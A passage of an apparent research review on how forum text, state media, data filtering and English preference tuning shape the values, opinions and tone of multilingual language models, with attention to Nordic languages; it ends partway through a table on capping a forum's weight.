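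In a broader study, *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) examined these alternatives by tuning four finished assistants and their base models on English data and testing them in 20 languages. Preference tuning on the same English pairs again reduced toxicity in other languages. But sentence matching predicted the size of the effect only for one assistant, Gemma 2 9B, and its base model. In most models, the amount of web text in a language was a better predictor, with moderate correlations (0.4 to 0.6). Toxicity fell little in Dutch, even though it is closely related to English.

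These results suggest that Swedish and Danish should benefit more than a language with little web text, such as Maltese. For Thai, distance from English may weaken the effect. Finnish is unrelated to English but has a fairly large web, so the two predictors conflict. Larger models may narrow such gaps. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models that had each learned a single language and found their representations similar enough that a simple rotation could map one onto another. The similarity grew with the amount of data, the size of the models and the closeness of the languages. This means that some of the common structure comes from language itself.

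Neplenbroek and colleagues also found side effects that an average toxicity score does not measure. After the English tuning, Llama 3.1 answered in the wrong language more often. In one example, its reply to a German prompt was harmless but no longer in German. The two Aya models, which their developers had deliberately trained on many languages, became less toxic without this problem, although their text became less fluent.

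The assistants became more toxic when the researchers trained them only to imitate non-toxic comments from news sites. Readers' comments are very different from an assistant's answers, but this result is a reason not to assume that training on example answers alone removed whatever manner GPT-SW3 had learned from Flashback.

The pattern was the reverse for stereotypes. Training models to imitate English sentences that counter stereotypes about gender, race and age reduced measured bias in other languages more reliably than preference tuning did, though the preference dataset had only 1,100 pairs. The gains extended to some kinds of bias that the English sentences did not address. However, most of the test sentences were translations of American ones. In one comparison in *Lost in Translation* (2026), the bias scores of individual English items correlated at 0.69 with those of reworded English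 versions, but at only 0.16 with those of Hindi translations. A lower score on a translated test may therefore be weak evidence about prejudice among speakers of the language, or in the model.

### Ranking Danish answers with English preferences

Developers can also use a reward model trained on English preferences to judge answers in another language. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) reports that a reward model trained in one language can improve summaries and dialogue in another, sometimes more than a reward model trained in the target language.

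In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used English preferences to tune assistants in Danish and five other European languages besides English. They translated 20,000 English prompts and had two existing assistants, EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B, write 64 answers to each prompt in each language. A reward model trained only on English preferences scored the answers. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with one about two standard deviations below the average, then tuned the assistants on these pairs.

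The gains were small but fairly consistent. EuroLLM's average on Danish tests of reading, knowledge and grammar rose from 65.0 to 66.1, and its scores also improved slightly in Norwegian and Swedish, which were not in the tuning data. Training EuroLLM to imitate translated answers in all seven languages lowered its Danish score by 8.5 points. Another language model compared open-ended Danish answers from before and after preference tuning and rated the tuned version's answers better 53.8 percent of the time, the smallest gain among the seven languages. With a second judge, the figure was 51.1 percent, close to a tie.

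These tests measure quality rather than values, but they also suggest a limit on how far English preferences can reduce a forum's influence. The assistant writes all 64 candidates in Danish, and the reward model, trained on English preferences, can only select from them. It can favour friendly candidates over curt ones, but if all 64 share a habit that the assistant picked up from Danish text, such as forum posts, the habit stays whichever candidate is selected.

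The reward model's training also matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested the reward model that Zhang and colleagues used, among others, on cultural material. That model often scored the same content differently in different languages and was most consistent when the prompt was in Chinese. The paper attributes this to the underlying language model, which had learned mainly from Chinese text. This inconsistency does not harm the Danish method if the ranking within Danish is sound, but on questions about customs or manners, the ranking might reflect what is usual in Chinese or English.

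Other recent work also finds that transfer weakens where a model knows a language poorly. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that preferences learned in English carry over to most languages, but that the benefit depends heavily on the model's initial skill in each. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), which studies a form of reinforcement learning, reports strong transfer among languages with large or moderate amounts of data, but weaker transfer to Swahili and Telugu. English was often not the best language to train in. For two of the models, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese more than training in any other non-Chinese language.

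*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews research that found models also refuse harmful requests less reliably in some smaller languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that a model may distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally in such a language and still fail to refuse. Shared representations are therefore not always enough, because the model also has to connect them to the behaviour it learned in English.

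### Political opinions

Toxicity is an easy case, because insults and obscenities are explicit and every language has them. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested a subtler one, political opinion. They took 10,000 English statements from party manifestos, half left-wing and half right-wing, and built two sets of preference pairs in which the model could agree or disagree with a statement. The preferred responses were left-wing in one set and right-wing in the other. They tuned Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 separately on each set.

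The researchers then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting guides in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Tuning in English shifted their answers almost equally in all five languages. The main exception was right-tuned Llama, whose answers on the welfare state differed significantly between languages. The shift was smaller when the models wrote short opinion pieces instead of choosing an answer, and even the right-tuned models' pieces usually leaned left.

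This is the best evidence that English preference tuning can change a model's stated opinions in other languages, and not just its wording, but it covers only two models and five major languages. Weeber and colleagues expect opinions in languages with less pretraining text to be even less likely to differ from those in English, presumably because the model has less material from which to form a separate opinion. The toxicity experiments, however, suggest that English training has less effect on such languages. These could both be true if a model that has seen little of a language initially gives the same opinions in it as in English, but those opinions change more slowly when training changes the English ones.

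Swedish fits neither description well, because GPT-SW3 was probably trained on enough Swedish conversation both to learn a separate conversational style and to link Swedish closely with English.

Weeber and colleagues also trained directly on the opinions they later tested, whereas ordinary preference data contain few pairs in which one answer supports stricter policing and the other opposes it. The experiment shows that developers could deliberately change a Danish model's politics by training it in English, but not that routine tuning does so.

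### Bluntness, officials and family roles

A few experiments have tested whether behavior learned in one language carries over to others. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that parameter changes learned from English dialogue shifted the personality of a Korean and a Chinese model in the intended direction. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), steering models with directions learned from Chinese data on social values also raised their value scores in five other languages.

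Some traits seem to transfer between languages better than others. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) describes a model trained to be brief and to reply with Socratic questions. Across seven languages, the brevity transferred, but the questioning did not transfer reliably. This is weak evidence at most, because the test used ten prompts per language and the model asked only three questions in ten replies even in English. *MET* (2026) found that training in moral reasoning transferred between linguistically similar languages rather than culturally similar ones. Training in either Korean or Hindi, which share a word order, improved results in the other by 2.1 points, while training in Chinese improved Korean results by only 0.8 points and training in Korean slightly worsened Chinese results. If this holds for Nordic languages, Danish preferences would help a Swedish model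 more than a Finnish one, despite the cultural similarities between Finland and Sweden.

Finished assistants vary in manner between languages. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice on personal relationships from eight models in 12 languages. Answers written directly in Germanic languages showed less attention to the other person's feelings and less emotion than answers in English. Answers in Romance languages differed from English in much the same way, which weakens the case for blaming blunt forums. The cause could as easily be the warmth that annotators reward in English, real differences in how people give advice, or a measure that detects expressions of sympathy more readily in English.

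There is less evidence on family roles. *EuroGEST* (2025) tested three European assistants for 16 gender stereotypes in the official languages of the EU, including Danish, Swedish and Finnish. In most languages, the models associated men with strength and leadership and women with beauty and empathy. The stereotype that men are providers, the closest of the 16 to a family role, was neutral or reversed in most languages. These results do not show what the models had learned before post-training, or whether English tuning changed it. Local prejudices may vary more. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), gender stereotypes differed fairly little between languages, but stereotypes about people from particular regions differed significantly between English and other languages in many models.

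None of these experiments measured distrust of officials or began with a habit that a model had learned from one forum, so any claim about how English preference tuning affects such habits is an inference. The loss function depends on the differences between the two answers in a pair. English pairs often contrast a rude answer with a kind one, so they probably soften a Danish model's bluntness to some extent, perhaps more than Danes find natural. Hardly any pair contrasts an answer that trusts the municipality's caseworker with one that assumes she is lying, or an answer that treats childcare as the mother's job with one that leaves it to both parents. If both answers in every pair take the same thing for granted, training does not directly push the model to change it.

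It might still change by accident. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) further trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 invented texts that express compassion for animals. They then trained copies on example answers in English. Some copies were trained on general answers from the Dolly collection, which GPT-SW3's developers also used, and others on programming exercises. A language model scored the compassion in the copies' answers to questions in English and other languages.

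| Training after the compassion texts | English questions | Questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| General example answers | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Programming exercises | 65.2% | 48.6% |

Training on the general answers lowered the compassion score by about two fifths in both columns, although those answers were meant only to make the model helpful. Reinforcement learning with a reward model for helpfulness resulted in an even lower score, 15.4 percent across all languages combined. So English post-training can weaken a value in many languages even when it doesn't target that value.

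A second test, on broader moral questions, gave a less clear result. In English, the model trained on general answers scored 25.5 points below the one trained on programming, but the gap disappeared when the test also included Malay and Hindi. Seawell and colleagues attribute this largely to the programming model's tendency to answer Hindi questions in Hindi, which it wrote poorly, while the other model mostly answered in English.

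The compassion result weakens the argument that a forum's unspoken norms will survive English preference tuning simply because the preference data never mention them. But the 3,000 compassion texts were added after pretraining, whereas GPT-SW3 was exposed to the habits of its two forums during pretraining, in far more text. The model trained on the compassion texts also expressed the value it learned in several languages, including English. A norm learned only from Swedish parents writing to one another may be tied much more closely to Swedish, and English training would then affect it less.

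## State media as a test of whether a dominant source shows in finished assistants

English post-training may remove a forum's influence from the finished assistant, but nobody has tested this. Researchers have tested something similar for state media, which can also supply much of the text about a subject in one language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles. The slant of state media is easier to identify than a forum's. Few people could describe the typical opinion of a Familjeliv user, but it is obvious which answer the Chinese government would prefer when someone asks whether China is an autocracy.

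*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces state media text from training corpora to the answers of commercial assistants. Five of its six studies concern China, and the last compares 37 countries.

### Scripted news in training data

The Chinese government sends scripts to newspapers for them to print. Waight and colleagues started with about 530,000 articles that an earlier project had traced to such scripts, and added about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, and counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Human readers checked a sample of pairs and judged that at least 86 percent of those just above this threshold involved copying.

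About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3 and 24 percent, depending on the keyword. A source that makes up little of a corpus can therefore still supply much of its text on one subject. The same is presumably true of forums. Familjeliv supplied about a tenth of the Swedish text in the Nordic Pile, but its share of the text about babies who won't sleep must be much higher.

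Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most shared only some passages with a state article, which suggests that official phrases had spread across the Chinese web. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary for the politics website Good Authority, puts state text at 41 times the amount of Chinese Wikipedia. That figure overstates the difference because it counts Wikipedia text only on pages with a Wikipedia address. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they searched for state articles, the ratio was about 12.

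Companies do not disclose the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers looked for memorised text. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models' training data included such text, but it does not show how much, because the researchers chose phrases that state media repeat often.

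### Further pretraining on state media

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose training data had contained very little Chinese. They trained each copy of the model on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same subjects from the same years, or general Chinese web pages that matched neither. They saved each copy at regular intervals and trained every saved version on the same English example answers. GPT-4o then compared each saved version's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a Llama model further trained only on the example answers.

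After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 web pages answered yes, but the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

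Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to testing the whole chain from source to assistant. It changes the training text but keeps the post-training the same, and a slant learned in Chinese remains after training in English. But the post-training consisted only of example answers. Preference tuning, which reduced toxicity across languages more reliably than example answers did, might have removed more of the slant.

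The state articles also came last in pretraining, when text tends to have more influence. A reviewer of the paper objected that commercial models learn from a much more varied mixture, of which state text is a small part. The researchers agreed that the experiment only demonstrates a plausible mechanism. Their confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

The effect spread to other languages in proportion to the written characters they share with simplified Chinese. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, and it also reached English. Since Swedish and Danish share much of their vocabulary, some habits from the two Swedish forums may have carried over into GPT-SW3's Danish, but nobody has checked.

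### Commercial assistants in Chinese and English

If state media influence commercial assistants too, the assistants' answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. The research assistants chose that answer as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

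The gap was larger in more capable models. Another language model rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, and in 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

These audits show that even after post-training, the assistants' answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English. They can't show that state media caused the difference, since Chinese text written without official involvement may also be more favourable to China than English text is.

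### Thirty-seven countries

The comparison across countries deals with part of this problem. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their language's speakers. They asked two GPT and two Claude models a total of 4,941 questions about the countries' politics, in each country's own language and in English. For countries that Reporters Without Borders scores low on press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English.

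Most of the models in the published paper have been retired, but according to Good Authority, the researchers found the same pattern with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Norway and Iceland were among the original 37 countries. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be less favourable in the local language. Waight and colleagues connect this with research suggesting that competition between news outlets increases demand for negative news. Forums full of complaints about the authorities could also make models less favourable in the local language, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

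A correlation across countries could also have other causes. Countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark in many ways, including how much people write online and what they dare to write. Much of the effect could come from ordinary people's caution rather than from state articles. Either would be an effect of media control in a broad sense, but only the articles resemble a single dominant source.

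### How much answers differ by language

Studies of other political and moral questions have less consistent results. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration, gender and public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for from those against, then used it to measure which side the neutral ones leaned towards. This avoids judging a Thai text by a Western scale of left and right, because the model's own arguments in Thai define the two sides.

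The prompts for each combination also varied in wording, in genre and in the aspect of the topic they asked about. Differences between passages within the same combination accounted for 88 percent of all variation. Of the remaining 12 percent, language accounted for 62 percent and the choice of model for 12 percent. Language therefore explained

0.62 × 12 ≈ 7.4 percent

of the total, five times as much as the model but far less than the way the request was put. Hardly any of this was a general lean of one language. A language might lean towards one side on democracy and not on renewable energy.

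A study of Swiss referendums, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), put the same ballot questions to eight models in Switzerland's four national languages. The table shows five of the models, starting with the least consistent.

| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |
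| Llama | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Claude | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |

Mistral's votes seem different in Romansh, the smallest of the four languages, but it refused to answer 42 percent of the questions there. If each refusal counted as a no, its share of yes votes would fall to about 48 percent. Only Llama and Mistral showed statistically significant differences between languages. GPT-5.4 gave almost the same answers in all four languages, so a model's answers don't have to change in a small language.

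The two studies are compatible, because the emphasis of a neutral passage can change without any change in how its writer would vote. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) also reports little difference between languages. Models gave nearly the same answers in English, Russian, French and Chinese to scenarios that set pairs of countries against each other.

Where answers do differ, they don't seem to follow the opinions of the language's speakers. Amayuelas and colleagues found no match with cultural values beyond chance. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' decisions in moral dilemmas with those of native speakers who had judged dilemmas in their own language, and found only sparse and inconsistent links to the speakers' values. This would be expected if models learned from unrepresentative sources such as forums, but random error or poor translation would also produce it.

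### Four explanations

Pretraining text is the best-supported explanation for the differences on China, because the Llama experiment changed only that. It is a plausible but unproven explanation for the broader differences. Amayuelas and colleagues predicted each model's pattern across languages and topics from the average of the other ten, with a correlation of 0.61. The models came from nine developers, who probably used much of the same public web text. But the models also received the same translated prompts, which could have produced a common pattern even if their training text had no common source.

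Uneven post-training could create a gap between languages even if the pretraining text had the same slant in all of them. Developers might train an assistant in English to discuss governments critically, and this training might have less effect in Turkmen. If the assistant were simply more complimentary in Turkmen as a result, it would praise other countries too. Waight and colleagues checked this by asking about the United States and China in the languages of the 37 countries, and the link with press freedom disappeared. Post-training may still matter if it corrects a slant from pretraining fully in English but only partly in other languages.

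The developer's choices also matter. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 percent of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. But a developer's home country alone does not determine how a model answers. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) quotes a current Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, that answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

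Translation is harder to rule out. The word for "autocrat" or "gender policies" may sound harsher in one language than in another, so a translated question is never exactly equivalent to the original. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated this effect by swapping near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding". The swaps moved the neutral passages by 0.163 points on their scale, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. They conclude that a new translation would have to matter substantially more than a synonym to explain the effect of language.

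That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a new translation changes several phrases at once. If three phrases each had an independent effect as large as the synonyms, together they would move the result by

√3 × 0.163 ≈ 0.28 points

which is the whole effect of language. The other phrases probably matter less than the synonyms, which the researchers' own check of the translations had flagged as the riskiest part. Still, only a second, independent translation would settle the question.

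The evidence suggests that assistants do not adapt to the user on purpose, for example by taking a question in Danish as a sign that a Dane is asking. Their answers in Danish are no kinder to Denmark than their answers in English, as they would be if assistants were flattering the user's country. In a smaller experiment, Waight and colleagues asked three models, in 56 languages and without naming a country, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. Even when the country where the language is spoken schedules a dose at a different age from the United States, the models gave the American age between 51 and 69 percent of the time. An assistant that deliberately adapted to its users would have given the local age much more often.

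The experiment also shows that English text can outweigh a dominant local source. A health ministry is almost the only source of its country's official vaccination schedule. When 98 percent of a language's speakers live in one country, GPT-4o gave that country's age for only about 17 percent of the doses that differ from the American schedule. When 60 percent of speakers live in one country, it did so for 8 percent. Local text had some influence, but the model usually gave the American answer.

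Researchers can test adaptation more directly by stating the user's or the model's identity separately from the language. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave models moral questionnaires in Chinese and English, with and without telling them they were Chinese or American, and reported that American values persist in Chinese models. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had models play supporters of Argentine political movements in English, Spanish and French. The roles did not change the differences between languages uniformly. Qwen-2.5 showed clear differences only when it played a role, while Mistral Large's differences disappeared when it did. Adaptation to a stated identity therefore can't fully explain the effect of changing the language.

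### Where the parallel with forums breaks down

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a great deal of text of one kind, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little training data and few speakers elsewhere. The large Nordic forums meet the volume and language conditions reasonably well but mostly fail the consistency condition.

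Consistency matters because next-token training teaches a model which continuations are most probable. If the answer is yes in nearly every passage about whether China is democratic, "yes" becomes the most probable continuation. In a forum thread, users give conflicting answers, and the model learns them all without strongly favouring one opinion. Some parts of a forum, such as Flashback's immigration section, are more one-sided and therefore more comparable to state media.

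State messages also spread far beyond their source, as the matches outside government and news sites show. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found material in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. Deduplication removes identical pages but not reworded versions of the same message. A forum thread, by contrast, usually exists in one place. Developers may train on it several times, as FinGPT's did with Suomi24, but repeating one quarrel eight times probably affects what a model presents as generally true less than hundreds of sites that appear to agree.

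Governments can also silence opposing views. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, explains that Russian web text on some subjects tends to express a single official view because the law suppresses the alternatives. Flashback cannot stop Swedish newspapers, blogs or Familjeliv from publishing other views.

An influence should therefore be easier to find with state media than with a forum, whose effect on stated opinions is likely to be weaker. A forum's effect on tone may be different, because users who disagree with each other can still share a blunt manner or a stock phrase. Flashback-GPT also picked up the moderators' notices about locked threads, which are close to a scripted message. But the state media studies measured how favourable an answer was, not how it addressed the user, so they offer little guidance on whether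 a forum's tone would survive in a finished assistant.

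## Replacing forum text with selected or translated text

Developers can also reduce a forum's influence by changing the rest of the corpus. One recent method keeps only the web pages that resemble instructive text. Another translates selected English pages into the smaller language. Both were developed to make models more capable, so any change in a model's values, manner or opinions is a side effect.

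### Keeping pages that resemble exams and instructions

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, looked for well-structured, knowledge-rich pages in FineWeb2, a corpus that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. They trained a separate classifier for each language:

1. They collected up to 80,000 examples of desirable text in the language.
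2. They added the same number of random FineWeb2 pages as undesirable examples, on the assumption that most web pages are neither well structured nor rich in knowledge.
3. An existing multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, turned the first 512 tokens of each example into a list of 768 numbers.
4. A small neural network learned to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
5. The network then scored every page in the corpus, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring ones.

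The examples in the first step define what counts as quality. They came from five collections. Four contain exam questions, instructions with human-written answers, and conversations with an assistant, but they had too little Danish. The Danish classifier therefore also needed examples from the fifth, the Aya Collection, which has 514 million AI-generated samples with no guarantee of quality. As a result, a Danish page probably scores well if it resembles AI-generated instructions.

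A model with a billion parameters, trained on only the top 10 percent of pages, matched the baseline's score on the MMLU knowledge test after as little as 15 percent of the training tokens. The scores were low, however. After full training, the French model answered 29.0 percent of the questions correctly and the baseline 27.1 percent, while guessing would give 25 percent.

The evidence for Danish is weaker. To have enough text, the researchers kept 65 percent of the Danish pages in their experiments. This raised accuracy by about one percentage point on two tests and not at all on a third. The Danish dataset they published keeps only 10 percent, or 4.1 million documents, and they did not test a Danish model with filtering that strict.

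### What happens to discussion

Messmer and colleagues did not count how much discussion their filter removes, and the best figures are for English. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a crawl of 200 billion tokens by format and subject, then examined what two well-known filters selected from it. The FineWeb-Edu filter keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational, and the DCLM filter keeps pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

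| Format or subject | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
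| Adult content | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Each filter selected 29 billion tokens, so the proportion of discussion that survived was

FineWeb-Edu: (0.044 × 29) / (0.083 × 200) ≈ 8 percent

DCLM: (0.124 × 29) / (0.083 × 200) ≈ 22 percent

Both filters discarded most of the discussion, but the DCLM filter discarded a larger fraction of the other text, so discussion made up a larger share of what remained. Both filters also raised the share of question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange, which Wettig and colleagues counted separately from discussion. A filter of this kind might keep a thread about treating a lame horse and drop one in which users tease a newcomer.

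It is hard to tell whether the FineWeb2 filter is more like DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's. Its examples of good text include many questions with answers, much like DCLM's. *SmolLM2* (2025), the report on a small English model, describes DCLM's text as more conversational. It reports that DCLM's text led to better results on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, while FineWeb-Edu's did better on school-style questions. When Messmer and colleagues applied their method to English, their model scored closer to the DCLM model on HellaSwag and on ARC, a test of school science, but closer to the FineWeb-Edu model on MMLU. This faintly suggests that some conversation survives the filter. Their chosen classifier gave its highest score in an English sample to an encyclopaedia-style entry on a county in Iran. A simpler classifier they also tried gave its highest score to a forum thread about a logic exercise.

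The filter also evaluates only the first 512 tokens of a page. It can therefore keep a long thread that opens with a careful question and then turns into a quarrel, and it may reject a friendly thread whose opening is sloppy.

The English figures may not carry over to other languages. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) built an educational filter for Romanian. Food and dining made up similar shares of the unfiltered Romanian and English text, but filtering raised the share in Romanian and lowered it in English. They also labelled each Romanian page by format, so counting forum text before and after filtering should be fairly easy.

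### Whose writing the filter removes

Selection affects some writers much more than others. By the same calculation as for discussion, the FineWeb-Edu filter kept about 56 percent of the text on science and technology but only 2 percent of the text on fashion and beauty and 4 percent of the text on social life, which includes dating. Such a corpus therefore contains very little by people who write mainly about relationships or clothes. In Swedish, a similar filter would presumably remove much of Familjeliv. Because the figures are broken down only by subject, they don't show whether the filter discards women's writing, or writing in a dialect, more often than other text on the same subject.

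The choice of benchmark affects these losses. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of text and used the results to predict the best mixture for two tests. The predicted mixture for MMLU cut social life from 4.8 percent of the text to 0.1 percent, while the one for HellaSwag raised it to 6.1 percent. Myntti and colleagues similarly found that training on narrative helped with questions about social situations but not with science. Exam questions still guide the selection of training text. *DAiSy* (2026), which describes a selection method for six large languages, uses questions from two multilingual exam collections as one target and scores from a multilingual FineWeb-Edu classifier as another. *FineWeb2* (2025) acknowledges that the tasks behind its filtering choices do not measure bias or diversity.

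Selection may not remove much abuse in return. Neither Messmer and colleagues nor Wettig and colleagues report how toxic the selected text is. The FineWeb-Edu filter removed almost all adult content, but DCLM's filter slightly increased its share. Unlike the Finnish toxicity filter, these classifiers do not test for hostility, so a well-organised article arguing that immigrants are lazy could score highly.

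A developer could probably keep some informal text without lowering measured ability much. Messmer and colleagues mixed unfiltered pages back into their filtered data. Their models' average benchmark rank (lower is better) was 5.16 with no unfiltered text, 5.09 with 5 percent and 5.40 with 10 percent. They concluded that adding unfiltered text does not help, but 5 percent did not worsen the average rank either. Since discussion is only a small part of unfiltered text, the experiment does not show what would happen if the whole 5 percent were discussion.

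### Translating the English web

Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, translated about 155 million English pages that scored highest in a quality filter into 36 mostly European languages. The translations total about 4.8 trillion tokens. Small translation programs, which work sentence by sentence, translated the pages into all 36 languages, and larger language models produced additional versions in some of them.

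The next table compares the amount of translated text with the amount of native text in HPLT 3.0. The last column assumes that a developer combines the two and trains on each once.

| Language | Translated tokens | Native tokens | Translated share if combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 118.6 billion | 111.8 billion | 51% |
| Finnish | 140.1 billion | 73.9 billion | 65% |
| Danish | 122.0 billion | 62.7 billion | 66% |
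| Icelandic | 152.1 billion | 6.1 billion | 96% |
| Maltese | 178.4 billion | 1.0 billion | 99% |

In the combined Danish corpus, a forum that supplied 10 percent of the native text would supply 3.4 percent of the total. But its share of the conversation written by Danes would stay the same, so its influence on how the model chats may not fall much unless the translations also contain discussion. Idahl and colleagues do not report how much discussion the translations contain.

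To test the corpus, the researchers trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated or native text. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, models trained on translated text needed about 28 billion tokens to match the final score of those trained on native text. After 100 billion tokens, their score was about 15 percent higher.

The gain may not come from translation itself. The English pages had passed a strict filter and the native pages had not, so the better source could explain the whole gain, as Idahl and colleagues concede. Many of the tests are also translated from English, which gives an advantage to a Danish model trained on translated American pages. Of the training documents most similar in meaning to the questions in ARC-Challenge, 82 percent came from the translated corpus.

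### What translation loses

Norwegian tests written by Norwegians gave the opposite result. Idahl and colleagues trained two models on native Norwegian text and two on translations, then tested them on completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. The models trained on native text scored higher on both tests throughout training, in both written standards of Norwegian. They also had a higher average score across 33 tasks. The models trained on translations did better on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests of common sense and elementary science. Idahl and colleagues cite earlier work on Arabic, Indonesian and Tamil that also found linguistic or cultural gaps in models trained on translations.

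A language model rated the translation-trained models' continuations of sentences in five languages at least as fluent as those of a model trained on native text. Human readers, however, preferred the native-trained models in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translation-trained ones only in one form of Norwegian. The readers made just 482 judgements, half of them in Swedish, so this result is preliminary. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on a language model alone to judge whether a model's writing in these languages sounds natural.

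None of these tests measures values, and Idahl and colleagues report no results on toxicity, stereotypes or opinions. They warn that the corpus favours factual prose and formal language over spoken, dialectal and culturally local text, and that its names, idioms and cultural knowledge remain tied to English. Translation also tends to narrow vocabulary and copy English sentence structure.

The likely effect on values therefore has to be inferred. Translated advice on childcare would carry American or British assumptions about parental leave and when a child should see a doctor. Assistants already tend to give the American age for a vaccine dose when asked in other languages, and translated pages would presumably strengthen this tendency. The English pages come from far more sites than a Danish forum corpus does, so no single community would dominate. But models in 36 languages would all depend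 on the same selection of 155 million pages.

The Norwegian models would suit a test of this because they have the same design and differ only in their pretraining text. Researchers could compare what the models write about immigrants, officials and family roles, although any difference could come from the choice of English pages, the translation, or both.

Idahl and colleagues recommend using translated text to complement native text. This seems right for values too, at least until someone measures them. Developers would still have to decide how to handle the native conversation they keep.

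### Capping a forum's weight

The simplest remedy is to limit how often the model trains on the forum's text. For example, a corpus of 10 billion words might have 2 billion from one forum, 0.5 billion from other conversation and 7.5 billion from everything else. The developer could first use only a quarter of the forum's text, then also repeat the other conversation four times.

| | Forum text used | Other conversation used | Forum's mixture weight | Forum's share of conversation | Conversation's share of the mixture |
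|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.0 billion | 0.5 billion | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| A quarter of the forum | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 5.9% | 50% | 11.8% |
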